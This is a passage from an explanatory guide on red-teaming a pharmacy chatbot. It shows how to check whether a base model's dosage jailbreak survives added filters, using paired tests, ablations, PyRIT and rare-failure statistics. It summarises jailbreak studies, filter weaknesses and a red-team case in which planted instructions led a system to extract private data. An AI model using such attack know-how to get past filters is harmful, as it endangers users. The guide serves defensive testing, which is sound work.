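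In the plain version, the software blocked every prompt that Jev scored at 0.5 or above. In the tiered version, it blocked prompts scoring 0.9 or above and passed those below 0.3 straight to the model. For scores in between, the model wrote an answer, Jev scored that answer without the prompt, and the software released it if the score was below 0.5.

| Configuration | Harmful prompts answered | Safe prompts refused |
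|---|---|---|
| No filter | 73.2% | 1.2% |
| Input filter, blocking at 0.5 | 2.4% | 10.8% |
| Tiered filter | 5.6% | 4.0% |
| Input filter, blocking at 0.765 | 4.6% | 4.0% |

The unfiltered model answered 527 of the harmful prompts. With the plain input filter, 17 of those prompts still got answers, a persistence rate of 3.2%, but about one in nine safe prompts went unanswered. For a pharmacy, such refusals could affect worried customers with legitimate questions. For example, the plain filter blocked "What is suicide?", which the tiered version let through.

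When Cognetti and Krishnamachari raised the plain filter's threshold until it refused as few safe prompts as the tiered version, it let fewer harmful prompts through than the tiered version did (last row of the table). Tuning the tiered version's thresholds as well reduced the share of harmful prompts answered to 3.9% at the same refusal rate, but they had chosen those settings on the same prompts they used to measure the result. When they instead chose settings on 60% of the prompts and tested on the rest, the advantage disappeared. The refusal rate on the new prompts was 14.0%, although they had tuned the filters to stay within 10%.

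The study has several limitations for developers. Its model has 1.5 billion weights, far fewer than the models behind most commercial assistants, and it answered 73% of harmful prompts, which left a filter unusually large room for improvement. A prompt counted as answered if the reply contained no refusal phrase and passed the filter, but when one of the researchers read 40 such replies from the unfiltered model, six were safe. The prompts are also public, so a filter's makers may have trained it on them or on similar ones. The plain filter let through 0.4% of one of the two collections of harmful prompts and 7.5% of the other, because Jev was less certain about the second. A developer who had used only the easier collection would have greatly overestimated the filter.

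A second experiment found a similar trade-off on a larger model. *SAFESHIELD* (Zhou, Sentis and Choudhary, 2026) added checks before and after Qwen3-4B and tested 200 harmful and 200 harmless prompts. The share of harmful prompts that failed rose from 69.0% to 88.0%, while the share of harmless prompts allowed fell from 98.5% to 89.5%. Cisco's report gives a better result, in which refusals on HarmBench rose from 92% to 99% once Llama Guard checked the assistant's input and output, but it doesn't give the effect on harmless requests. Without that number, a developer can't tell whether the filter blocks too much, so a test plan needs harmless requests as well.

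### Filters that also receive the documents

In these experiments on harmful prompts, the filters judged the prompt or the answer, but a product with retrieval may give the filter the whole input, including the retrieved documents. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) tested five models as input filters on 6,795 harmful questions, once with each question alone and once with five relevant Wikipedia paragraphs added. The question was equally harmful either way, so the verdict should have stayed the same. The filters changed their verdict in 10.9% of cases on average, and 72% of those changes were from right to wrong.

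Output filters, which judged the models' answers, changed 8.4% of their verdicts on average. The researchers read 150 of those changes and found that 64% were for the worse. The filters differed widely. Llama Guard 4 changed 24% of its verdicts as an input filter, more than any of the others, but was the steadiest of the three Llama Guard versions as an output filter. A developer who uses the same filter model on both inputs and outputs therefore needs to test it on both.

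Harmless reference documents seem to make filters judge the text around them as harmless too. On safe questions, two thirds of the input filters' changed verdicts were improvements, because the filters stopped blocking questions they had wrongly judged dangerous. A developer who looked only at over-refusal would conclude that the documents had improved the filter. A single document was enough to cause most of the effect. Letting the filter model reason for longer reduced the changes by only about 0.5 percentage points on inputs and 1.5 on outputs. Telling the filters to ignore the documents made changes less frequent in several cases, but for four of the five input filters, a larger share of the remaining changes were mistakes.

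The obvious remedy is to give the filter only the customer's message and the model's answer, but then it can't detect instructions planted in the documents. Some checks also need the documents. Zhou and colleagues had an output check that tested whether an answer agreed with the retrieved passages. When they withheld the passages from it, the share of correct decisions fell from 96.0% to 69.5%. The pharmacy could use a general harm filter that receives the conversation without the leaflets, and a separate check that compares any dose in the answer with the dose in the leaflet.

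### When several layers fail on the same attempt

Developers stack layers in the hope that one will catch what another misses. To work out how often all of them fail, one multiplies three probabilities:

P(harm reaches the user) = P(input passes) × P(model complies, given that the input passed) × P(output filter misses, given both)

This equation always holds. The mistake is to ignore the word "given" and use the filter's average miss rate on some other set of texts for the last term.

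Take an invented case. A tester uses the dosage exploit against the pharmacy's assistant 1,000 times. It looks like an ordinary question, so every attempt passes the input filter. The model gives a forbidden dose in 10% of attempts, which makes 100 bad answers. According to its maker, the output filter misses 5% of harmful texts. If that rate applied here, five bad answers would reach the customer:

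1 × 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.005, or 0.5% of attempts.

But suppose the maker measured the 5% on texts about weapons and fraud, while these answers read like a leaflet with one wrong number. On exactly these answers, the filter misses 40%. Now 40 of them reach the customer:

1 × 0.10 × 0.40 = 0.04, or 4% of attempts.

The filter is the same in both calculations. The maker's figure could be accurate and still understate the risk by a factor of eight.

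There are good reasons to expect layers to fail together. Many filters are themselves language models, which, as She and colleagues point out, exposes them to the same vulnerabilities as the models they protect. A disguise that gets a request past the model may also get it past the filter. Retrieved documents can affect every layer at once, because they make some models more likely to answer and make filters more likely to classify both the question and the answer as safe. If the chain passes the leaflets to every layer, one leaflet might weaken all three terms of the equation in the same conversation.

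The tiered Jev filter sent 36 answers to harmful prompts to its output review, all after an uncertain first score, and the review blocked seven. Some of the other 29 may have been safe, and the study doesn't give the review's catch rate on easier cases for comparison. Still, a developer who expected the review to block most of the uncertain cases would have been disappointed.

Zhou and colleagues tested their input and output checks separately and together on 400 HarmBench prompts. Attacks succeeded on 16.5% of the prompts with neither check running, 6.75% with only the output check, 0.25% with only the input check, and 0.25% with both. The output check alone stopped more than half of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, but adding it to the input check made no visible difference. The experiment was too small to show whether it helps there, because 0.25% of 400 is a single prompt.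 If the output check had stopped the same proportion of the remaining attacks, the expected number of successes would have been 0.4, which an experiment of this size can't distinguish from one. A layer's contribution depends on how many attacks the other layers miss, and when they miss almost none, measuring it takes far more attempts.

Dependence can also help the developer. If the exploit made the model produce wildly excessive doses, a filter that compares numbers might catch nearly all of them, so its miss rate on these answers would be lower than its average. The developer can't know in advance whether dependence will help or hurt. With downloaded weights, the developer can collect the bad answers that its own model gives to the dosage exploit and run the output filter on them. With a hosted model, the developer never sees the answers that the host's filter stops, so it may be unable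 to measure each term separately. It can still measure how often a forbidden dose gets through the whole assistant, which gives the product of all three terms without assuming independence.

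## How is a known exploit tested against the finished product?

A paired test measures how a developer's added layers affect a known exploit. The developer runs the same cases on the base model and the product, then compares the results case by case. The comparison shows which cases that work on the base model still work for a user of the product.

### Why the test has to include the whole product

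Microsoft's AI red team attacks the company's own AI systems to find their weaknesses. In *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025) describe what the team learned from more than 80 operations up to October 2024. They warn that testing only the model can overstate the danger, because some attacks that work on the model fail in the product. It can also miss weaknesses that lie outside the model.

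In one case, a service that used AI to process videos relied on an outdated piece of video software, and an attacker could upload a specially made file to reach the company's internal systems. Even a perfect test of the AI model would have missed this. In another operation, the team got an AI system to reveal some of its internal functions, planted instructions that made it write a script using them, and ran the script to extract private data. That attack depended on how the parts of the system were connected.

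Bullwinkel and colleagues rely on experience and five case studies, and they don't count how often model-only tests gave the wrong answer. *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters* (Xin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives some numbers on how such tests can overstate the danger. Xin, Chen and colleagues ran published jailbreaks against seven models and checked whether six filters would flag the prompts or the answers. Nearly every jailbreak could be detected by at least one filter, so they concluded that earlier studies of models alone may have overestimated how often the attacks succeed in practice. But a real product may run only one or two filters, so it could miss jailbreaks that another of the six would catch.

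### Listing the exploits and the harm each could do

The first step is to list the base model's known exploits and work out what each could do in this particular product. Microsoft's red team describes a weakness in five parts, which the pharmacy chain could fill in for the dosage exploit like this:

| Part | Meaning | The dosage exploit |
|---|---|---|
| System | The complete model or application under test | The assistant in the phone app, with its filters, leaflets and order records |
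| Actor | The person whom the testers imitate | A customer who wants stronger pain relief |
| Technique | The method, with the steps needed to repeat it | Framing the request so that the model recommends a dose |
| Weakness | What makes the attack possible | The base model will recommend doses above the leaflet's maximum |
| Impact | The harm that follows | The customer takes too much |

Besides hostile actors, Microsoft's team imitates ordinary users who trigger a failure by accident. Bullwinkel and colleagues think harmful content is probably worse when it reaches such a user than when somebody extracts it deliberately. A customer in pain who rewords her question after a refusal could trigger the dosage exploit without knowing it exists.

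Bullwinkel and colleagues advise testers to start with the impact and work backwards to the ways of causing it. This helps the chain set priorities. It should test the dosage exploit first and can leave an exploit that alters prescriptions until later.

The chain then turns the exploit into test cases. For example, applying the same framing to 20 medicines, in ten customer situations each, gives 200 cases. General collections of harmful prompts would be a poor substitute. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari, 2026) makes this point about a banking chatbot, whose attack success rate can mislead if the test prompts are unrelated to banking.

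Each case also needs a written definition of success that is the same for the base model and the product. In this test, an attempt succeeds if the reply recommends a dose above the leaflet's maximum. The chain shouldn't count a missing referral to a pharmacist as a success for the attacker, because nobody told the base model to refer anyone. Counting it would make the base model look worse than it is and the assistant's improvement look larger.

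### Confirming that the exploit works on the current base model

If an exploit doesn't work on the base model, its failure against the product shows nothing about the product's safeguards. For example, Xin and colleagues found that one jailbreak method succeeded on 97% of harmful requests against GPT-4 Turbo but on none against GPT-4o. A developer who had read only about the first result and built a product on GPT-4o would see the attack fail, and might wrongly conclude that the product's filter had blocked it.

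A newer model can be less safe than an older one. In the same study, a different jailbreak succeeded on 54% of requests against GPT-4 Turbo and 71% against the newer GPT-4o. The chain therefore has to test the exact version its assistant uses, with the same settings.

When a published exploit fails on the base model, the testers may have reproduced it badly. They can check by running it on the version where it was first reported, if the host still offers that version. If the exploit fails there too, their copy is probably wrong. If it works there, the current version resists that form of the exploit, although a different wording might still succeed.

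An exploit can also fail because the model isn't capable enough. Bullwinkel and colleagues give the example of instructions hidden in a code, which a small model may not understand but a larger replacement might.

For the pharmacy, suppose that 80 of the 200 cases succeed against the base model. The chain should keep the other 120 too, because its own additions might make some of them work.

### Using the entry points that customers use

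Next, the chain should run all 200 cases through the assistant on the website, the app and the voice line, and keep the results for each separate. Sending prompts straight to the chain's server might skip a filter in the app, or go through one that the voice line doesn't have.

The form of the input can matter as much as its content. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested a model that accepts both pictures and text. It usually refused illegal requests typed as text, but often complied when the testers placed the instructions on an image. On the pharmacy's voice line, an exploit might also fail for a reason unrelated to safety if the speech-to-text software drops or changes part of the wording, and a clearer recording might make it work again.

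Testing on the live service could create real orders or expose real customers' records. Microsoft's *AI Red Teaming Agent*, the guide to its hosted testing service, recommends testing in a "purple environment", a private copy of the product with similar resources. The copy needs the same model version, system prompt, leaflets, filters and permissions as the live assistant. Test accounts and invented orders can replace the customers' data. A few cases still have to run on the live service after release, in case the copy differs from it.

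Exploits that take several messages are harder to compare between the base model and the product, because the two may reply differently to the first message and the conversations then diverge. Testers can send the same fixed messages to both, whatever they reply. This keeps the comparison exact, but a later message may make no sense after an unexpected reply. Testers can instead give an attacker the same goal and the same number of turns against each, and count that goal as one case. This is closer to a real attack, but the attacker's choices may then account for some of the difference between the two results.

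### Recording which layer stopped each case

For every case, testers need a record of the input filter's verdict, the text the model produced, any tool call, the output filter's verdict and the reply the customer would receive. If the reply is a refusal, the rest of the record shows where the attempt failed.

The test has to keep the results from every layer together for each attempt, because separate totals for each layer can be misleading. When Xin and colleagues tried one jailbreak on GPT-4 Turbo, the model gave a harmful answer to only 6% of the requests, while 27% of the attempts passed OpenAI's moderation filter on both input and output. At least 21% of the attempts therefore got past the filter without getting a harmful answer from the model. With the filter in place, the attack could succeed at most 6% of the time, but someone who had only the filter's totals might have put its success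 rate at 27%.

Some hosts help with this record. Microsoft's Azure service offers annotations that show a filter's verdict and the severity for each category of harm, even when the developer has set the filter not to block anything. *GuardrailTraceAssessment*, a page in Amazon's AWS documentation, lists separate fields for the check on the input, the model's output and the check on the output. Records like these let a developer see much more than the final refusal. But Microsoft's standard categories are hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm, so the chain has to log its own dose check separately.

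In the invented test, the assistant stops 74 of the 80 cases that worked on the base model, and the other six reach the customer. The input filter stops 31, the model declines 28 once it has the system prompt and leaflets, and the output filter stops 15.

### Adding harmless requests

An assistant that refused every question would stop the dosage exploit completely. To detect this kind of false success, the developer adds harmless requests that resemble the dangerous ones.

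Xin and colleagues paired each of their 417 harmful requests with a harmless one on the same topic, such as a request for bomb-making instructions with a request for a history of bomb technology. One filter, Prompt Guard, flagged every harmless request. Its high detection rate in the tests on GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o, at least 97% of the prompts for every jailbreak, is therefore not evidence that it can tell harmful requests from harmless ones. Llama Guard was far more useful, since it caught 96% of the plainly worded harmful requests and flagged 6% of the harmless ones.

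The pharmacy can write a harmless twin for each of its 200 cases, with the same medicine and the same kind of customer. A twin might ask for the maximum dose on the leaflet, or whether to take the tablets with food. The pharmacy should write down the right response to each twin before the test, because referring the customer to a pharmacist is correct for some questions and an over-refusal for others. If the base model answers 198 of the 200 twins and the assistant answers 182, the assistant has turned away 18 customers (9%) whom it should have helped.

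### Reading the results of the 200 cases

The six exploit cases that still work are only part of the assistant's result. Four of the 120 cases that failed against the base model succeed against the assistant, so the full results are:

| | Succeeds against the base model | Fails against the base model | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeds against the assistant | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| Fails against the assistant | 74 | 116 | 190 |
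| Total | 80 | 120 | 200 |

The attack success rate is 80 out of 200, or 40%, for the base model, and 10 out of 200, or 5%, for the assistant. The persistence rate uses only the cases that worked on the base model:

6 / 80 = 0.075, or 7.5%.

We use "persistence rate" here for convenience. It isn't an established term, so a developer who reports a persistence rate should also give the two numbers used to calculate it.

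The table is needed because the overall rates don't separate inherited failures from new ones, which need different repairs. The rates would be 40% for the base model and 5% for the assistant regardless of which cases made up the assistant's ten failures. If all ten were among the 80 cases that worked on the base model, the persistence rate would be 12.5% and there would be no new failures. If all ten were among the other 120, the persistence rate would be zero and there would be ten new failures.

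The chain should examine each of the four new failures separately. A leaflet might have supplied a number that the model applied to the wrong person, or a line in the system prompt about being helpful might have made the model more likely to answer. The failures could also be due to chance, so the chain should repeat these cases on both the base model and the assistant before attributing them to anything it added.

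To judge whether chance could explain the overall improvement, the chain can use McNemar's test, a standard statistical test for paired yes-or-no results. The test ignores the six cases that succeeded both times and the 116 that failed both times, because they don't favour either side. That leaves the 78 cases whose result changed. If the exploit worked equally well on the base model and the assistant, each change would be as likely to go one way as the other, like a coin toss, and about 39 cases would go each way. The actual split is 74 to 4. The test turns this into a single number:

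(74 − 4)² / (74 + 4) = 4,900 / 78 ≈ 62.8.

If there were no real difference, this number would exceed 3.84 only about 5% of the time. A split as uneven as 74 to 4 would occur by chance less than once in a trillion tests. When only a few cases change, the formula is unreliable, so the chain should calculate the coin-toss probability directly.

That tiny probability assumes the 200 cases are independent, and they aren't quite. They use one framing and 20 medicines, so a filter that recognises the framing might stop dozens of cases at once. The improvement in these cases is real, but the test can't show that the assistant would do as well against a different exploit. It also doesn't measure whether the assistant is safe enough. Six customers who used the old exploit and four who found a new failure would still have received a dangerous dose. How precisely the 7.5% predicts future attempts depends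 on the number of cases, the number of repeats and the judge's mistakes.

### Switching off one layer at a time

The log records which layer stopped each case first, but a later layer might have stopped it too. To find out which layers the result depends on, the chain runs an ablation. It switches off one layer in its private copy, reruns the cases, and restores that layer before switching off the next.

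Suppose the chain repeats the 80 working cases and the 200 harmless twins and gets these invented results:

| Configuration | Exploit cases that succeed, out of 80 | Harmless requests refused, out of 200 |
|---|---|---|
| All layers on | 6 | 18 |
| Input filter off | 12 | 7 |
| Dose rule removed from the system prompt | 17 | 12 |
| Output filter off | 21 | 17 |

This assistant depends most on its output filter. That filter stopped only 15 cases in the log, but nothing comes after it, so all 15 reach the customer when the chain switches it off. The input filter stopped 31 cases, the most of any layer, but switching it off lets only six more through, because the model and the output filter stop the other 25.

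The results on harmless requests are another reason to re-examine the input filter, which accounts for 11 of the 18 over-refusals, while the output filter accounts for one. The chain probably shouldn't remove the input filter, since six more dangerous answers would outweigh 11 more helpful ones. It could try a less sensitive setting and run both sets of cases again.

The last row can also be used to estimate roughly how many cases would work at any entry point that lacks the output filter. If the chain forgot to install the filter on the voice line, about 21 of the 80 cases would probably work there, compared with only six in the app.

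Switching off one layer at a time can hide the value of a backup. When two filters stop the same cases, removing only one changes nothing, and a developer might decide that both are unnecessary. For example, Zhou and colleagues' output check made a visible difference only when their input check was off. The chain should therefore also include tests with pairs of layers switched off when they seem to do the same job.

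Changing more than one thing at a time also makes it hard to tell which change affected the result. A post on Microsoft's community site reports automated attacks on the same document-search app running on three base models. The attacks succeeded 0% of the time with GPT-4o mini, 2% with a Llama 3.1 model and 12.5% with a small model called Hermes 3. But GPT-4o mini ran on Azure, where the host's filter caught many of the attacks, while the other two ran in separate software called Ollama. The developer expected GPT-4o mini to score 0% even without the filter. That may well be right, but the test can't confirm it because the model and the filter changed together.

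Some filters can report what they would have blocked without blocking it. AWS's *Options for handling harmful content detected by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* calls this "detect mode". If the chain sets all its filters to detect mode, a single run shows what each one would have blocked in the same conversations, including those that an earlier filter would normally have ended. This run doesn't replace the test without the dose rule, because removing that rule changes what the model writes.

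If the host doesn't let customers switch off its filter, the chain can remove only its own layers and has to treat the model and that filter as a single unit.

### What software can do

Testing two hundred cases and their harmless counterparts through three entry points and in several configurations takes thousands of conversations. Software can send the requests and store the replies. One widely used option is PyRIT (Python Risk Identification Tool), which Microsoft created for its own red team and offers for free. Version 1.0.0 came out in July 2026, according to Rubinlake's *PyRIT Assess*.

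Microsoft's *PyRIT* tool can send prompts to the major companies' models and to a developer's own web service, and it can operate a website through a browser. The pharmacy could therefore use it on both the base model and the finished website. PyRIT also saves the conversations and scores, produces variations of a prompt, and runs attacks that develop over several messages. For runs that have to be reproducible, Microsoft recommends PyRIT's command-line scanner, which can repeat a whole set of tests with one command.

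For a paired test, the developer has to control how much the attack software varies its prompts. *Building Safe GenAI Applications* (Purpura, Wadhwa et al., 2025) describes a common design in which one model writes an attack, another judges the reply, and the first uses that judgement to improve the attack. This design is good for finding new weaknesses, but if the chain runs it separately on the base model and the assistant, the software will write different prompts for each, and the two-by-two table will no longer compare identical cases. The chain can save the prompts from the first run and replay them on the other system, then let the software adapt its prompts in a separate test.

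The judge also has to stay the same. Early versions of PyRIT looked for fixed words, such as "Sorry" as a sign of refusal, and later ones ask a language model to decide. *Scoring Scorers* (Song, 2026) reports that these model judges sometimes flagged harmless replies that sounded dangerous and missed harmful content surrounded by polite disclaimers. Song's team at Microsoft collected several hundred human-graded examples to measure how often each judge is right. PyRIT identifies a judge by its instructions, scoring rules, model and settings together, since a change to any of these could change its verdicts. If the chain updated its judge between the two halves of the test, some of the 78 changed results might come from the judge rather than the assistant.

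A mistaken verdict of success can also cut a test short. PyRIT's multi-message attacks stop as soon as the judge reports success, so if the judge is wrong, PyRIT never sends the later messages that might have worked.

The software may also miss what the product does beyond writing replies. The Cloud Security Alliance, in *Agentic AI Red Teaming* (2026), warns that PyRIT doesn't observe tool calls. If the pharmacy's assistant replies "I can't open that order" after its software has already fetched the record, PyRIT may score the reply as a refusal. The assistant might also claim to have opened an order when it hasn't, so the pharmacy chain has to compare each conversation with its order system's logs.

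Microsoft's hosted AI Red Teaming Agent, which is built on PyRIT, checks tool use for some products. According to the December 2025 version of its guide, its tests for forbidden actions and leaks of sensitive data use a single message in English and work only with certain products hosted on Microsoft's platform. The cloud version also removes the attack prompts from the results, which would make it harder for the chain to match each case with its result on the base model.

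### What people still have to do

A tool can't determine which harms matter to the chain or what its assistant should say to a parent with a feverish child. PyRIT's ready-made collections cover harms that many products share, but the dosage cases depend on this chain's leaflets and its rule about referrals, so someone who knows the product has to write them.

People are also good at inventing attacks. Purpura and colleagues cite research in which human panels did much better than the automated methods of the time at attacks spread over several messages. But they also report that crowdsourced attacks tend to follow the same few templates, so hiring more people doesn't always produce more variety. The pharmacy might do best to have a few people try the assistant freely, then use PyRIT to repeat the successful attacks on a larger scale.

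An expert needs to make the final judgement on medical answers. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that language models work well as judges for simple questions, such as whether a reply contains hate speech, but are less reliable in specialised fields such as medicine. A reply that recommends "one more tablet" may be safe or dangerous depending on the tablet's strength and what the customer has already taken. A pharmacist should read all ten of the assistant's apparent failures and a sample of the 190 replies that the judge passed, since any dangerous answers the judge missed would be among those 190.

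## How many attempts are needed before an exploit can be called closed?

Testing can show that an exploit's success rate is probably below a chosen limit, but not that the exploit never works. For example, if about 300 independent attempts all fail, the success rate is probably below 1%. A single failed attempt shows very little, because a language model's replies vary. The software running the model usually picks each piece of text at random, using probabilities the model assigns.

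Suppose one of the pharmacy's dosage cases produces a dangerous answer in 10% of attempts. A tester who tries it once has a 90% chance of missing the problem. The pharmacy chain tried each case once in its paired test, so some of the 74 cases that its assistant stopped may still occasionally produce dangerous answers.

### What a clean run rules out

Assume that an exploit works with the same probability, p, on every attempt, and that no attempt affects another. The chance that it fails n times in a row is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper limit on p is the value at which a clean run of n attempts would happen only 5% of the time:

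(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For 300 clean attempts, this gives 0.0099, or about 1%. When n is large, the result is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies it to safety tests of AI models.

| Attempts, all blocked | 95% upper limit on the success rate |
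|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

If the exploit's true success rate is above the limit, fewer than 5% of tests will produce a clean run. A clean run doesn't mean there is a 95% chance that the exploit is closed, because that chance also depends on how likely it seemed before the test that the exploit still worked.

The chain should decide how many attempts to make before it starts. If one attempt succeeds, the chain would need 473 attempts in total, not 300, to support the same 1% limit. When the failure is a dangerous dose, the chain would presumably rather repair it than run more attempts to outweigh it. After a repair, the count starts again at zero, because the earlier attempts tested a different version.

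A tester needs far more attempts to show that a patch has reduced a rate that was already low. Kaur calculates that they need about 3,679 attempts on each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 1% to 0.5%.

### Why 1% can still be too high

If an exploit works 1% of the time, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is

1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 0.63, or 63%.

The attempts could come from one persistent attacker or from 100 customers who each ask once. For a live service, *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) suggests multiplying the number of requests by the failure rate to get a first estimate of the number of failures. If 5,000 customers a month worded their questions the way the dosage exploit needs, a 1% failure rate would mean about 50 dangerous answers a month. To support a limit of one a month (0.02%), the chain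 would need about 15,000 attempts without a failure.

These calculations use one success rate for every attempt, but real cases differ, and the average rate doesn't show how much an attacker gains by trying again. If every case works 5% of the time, over 99% of the cases will have worked at least once after 100 tries each. If one case in 20 always works and the others never do, the average is also 5%, but only 5% of the cases will have worked.

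Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, estimate this from a small test. They make n attempts at each harmful request and fit a curve to the spread of success rates across requests. They then predict the share of requests that will still have failed every time after a larger number of attempts, N:

share unbroken after N = share unbroken after n × (n/N)^α

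α comes from the fitted curve and is small when many requests are almost impossible to break. If 80% of requests are unbroken after 100 attempts and α is 0.1, the formula predicts that about 64% will be unbroken after 1,000. In the paper's experiments, predictions for 1,000 attempts based on the first 100 were off by 1.66 percentage points on average, compared with 12.04 for a simpler method.

Feng and colleagues also found that the ranking of attacks can change with the number of attempts. One attack on GPT-4.1-mini succeeded less often than another on the first attempt but had overtaken it by the fifteenth. A developer who tries each exploit only once could therefore fix the wrong one first.

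### Repeats, different prompts and exploit families

The chain could make 300 attempts by sending one prompt 300 times or by sending 300 different prompts once each. An exploit family is the set of prompts that use the same basic trick. If every attempt fails, and if the prompts are a random sample of their family, the 95% limits are:

| Test | Limit for any one tested prompt | Limit for the family |
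|---|---|---|
| 1 prompt, 300 times | Works in at most 1% of attempts | Almost none |
| 30 prompts, 10 times each | Works in at most 26% of attempts | At most 9.5% of prompts would work at least once in ten attempts |
| 300 prompts, once each | Works in at most 95% of attempts | Works in at most 1% of attempts on average |

To learn about a family, the chain usually gains more from a new prompt than from another repeat. But testers often write many prompts from one template, and these tend to succeed or fail together. Each one then adds less information than an unrelated prompt would. Statisticians measure the loss with the design effect:

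design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of attempts in each group, and ρ measures how alike the results within a group are, from 0 (no more alike than results from different groups) to 1 (identical). Dividing the number of attempts by the design effect gives roughly the equivalent number of independent attempts. In one of Kaur's examples, groups of 25 prompts with a ρ of 0.1 have a design effect of 3.4. With that design effect, 300 attempts are equivalent to about 88 independent ones, and the limit after a clean run rises from 1% to about 3.4%. Kaur treats this as an approximation and, for formal reports, recommends a statistical model that includes the grouping.

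Repeats of the same prompt can be even more alike. *Who Gets Named* (2026), which is not a safety study, collected an average of 20 replies per prompt and found a ρ of 0.258, so its 2,400 replies were worth about 407 independent ones. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) explains that a group whose results always agree counts as a single observation.

A developer can deal with this by choosing the groups before analysing the results. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) puts a prompt, its paraphrases and all the replies to them in one group. *evalci* (2026) describes a free software library that calculates intervals by resampling whole groups instead of single replies. For exploits, the natural group is the family, and a report should give the numbers of families, prompts and attempts separately. All 200 of the pharmacy chain's cases use one framing, so the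 chain has tested one exploit family, however often it repeats them.

Kaur shows how a published result can mix up prompts and replies. According to Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, the model gave a reply more harmful than a standard refusal on four of 328 test prompts. That gives a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the share of prompts that can cause such a reply. But the testers collected five replies per prompt, 1,640 in all, and the card doesn't give the number of harmful replies, so readers can't work out how often a user would receive one.

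If a human attacker adapts each message to the previous reply, Kaur counts the whole campaign as one attempt, even if it contains 100 messages. One campaign can still be strong evidence. Suppose a tester can break 90% of unsafe products but only 10% of acceptably safe ones. If that tester fails, the odds that the product is unsafe fall by a factor of nine. If the tester could also break 85% of the safe products, the odds would fall by a factor of only 1.5. These rates are invented, and a developer would have to estimate the real ones on systems whose weaknesses are already known.

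### How precise is the pharmacy's 7.5%?

The assistant's persistence rate comes from six successes in 80 cases, and another 80 cases of the same kind would probably give a somewhat different figure. The Wilson method turns such a result into a 95% interval. With an observed rate p, n cases and z = 1.96, the formulas are:

centre = (p + z²/2n) / (1 + z²/n)

half-width = z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²) / (1 + z²/n)

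For p = 0.075 and n = 80, the centre is 9.45% and the half-width is 5.96%, so the interval runs from about 3.5% to 15.4%. The true rate could plausibly be half or double the measured one. If the chain tested four times as many cases and found 24 successes in 320, the interval would narrow to between 5.1% and 10.9%. Both intervals are somewhat too narrow because the cases aren't fully independent.

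The chain could also repeat each of the 74 stopped cases 20 times. If all 1,480 attempts failed, the average success rate across those cases would be below about 0.2%. The exploit in any one case could still work up to 14% of the time, because it would have been tried only 20 times.

### Forecasting failures that a small test doesn't contain

The chain may have a few hundred test prompts, while its customers will send many thousands of questions in wordings that nobody tested. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use results from a small set of prompts to predict results for a much larger one. They estimate the probability that each test prompt produces the forbidden result, even if that probability is tiny. The highest of these probabilities is likely to rise as more prompts are added, and they found that this rise often follows a regular pattern.

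Take the most effective prompt in a set and call its success probability p. According to the pattern, each tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies −ln p by about the same factor. Jones and colleagues estimate that factor from the ten most effective prompts in the test. In this invented example, the factor is two thirds:

| Number of prompts | −ln p | Success probability of the most effective prompt |
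|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6.91 | 0.1% (measured) |
| 1,000 | 4.61 | 1% (measured) |
| 10,000 | 3.07 | 4.6% (forecast) |
| 100,000 | 2.05 | 13% (forecast) |

To check their method, Jones and colleagues had a model write many prompts asking for dangerous information about 19 chemical and biological substances. They used small samples of these prompts to forecast Claude models' results on much larger samples, then compared the forecasts with the actual results. When they forecast from 900 prompts to 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value, compared with 72% across all the sample sizes they tried.

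A factor of ten is a wide margin, since a forecast of 1% would count as accurate if the true rate were anywhere between 0.1% and 10%. The average error across all settings was a factor of about 50, so some of the misses must have been very large. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, which is more dangerous for a developer than forecasts that are too high.

Most of these tests used the model's internal probability of producing one particular sentence, which takes little compute to calculate but ignores every other way of giving the same forbidden answer. A smaller and more realistic test collected at least 100 replies to each of 10,000 prompts from Claude 3.5 Haiku and searched them for a key word. In 75% of cases, the method correctly predicted whether the best prompt would work more than half the time. A developer without access to the internal probabilities would have to use this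 second version, which takes more compute.

The method assumes that test prompts come from the same source as prompts in real use and that attackers don't adapt to the model. Jones and colleagues tested it only up to a thousandfold increase in the number of prompts, so a forecast for billions of requests would go far beyond their evidence.

The assumption about the source of the prompts is hard to meet with public test sets. Kaur compared two of them with 9,089 real messages to chatbots and found that the test prompts were about three times as similar to one another as to the real messages. The real messages were ordinary ones, though, so real attacks might resemble the test sets more closely. An ordinary customer can trigger the dosage exploit by accident, so the chain would do better to base its prompts for that exploit on questions its customers have asked.

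### When the judge is wrong

All these calculations assume that the judge never makes a mistake. When successes are rare, even a fairly good judge can produce more false alarms than correct ones. Its sensitivity is the share of real successes that it recognises as successes, and its specificity is the share of failed attempts that it recognises as failures. The rate it reports is

observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity).

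Solving for the true rate gives a correction that dates from 1978, which Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend for language models used as judges:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a judge with 80% sensitivity and 98% specificity reports that 3% of attempts succeeded:

(0.03 + 0.98 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.98 − 1) = 0.01 / 0.78 ≈ 0.013, or 1.3%.

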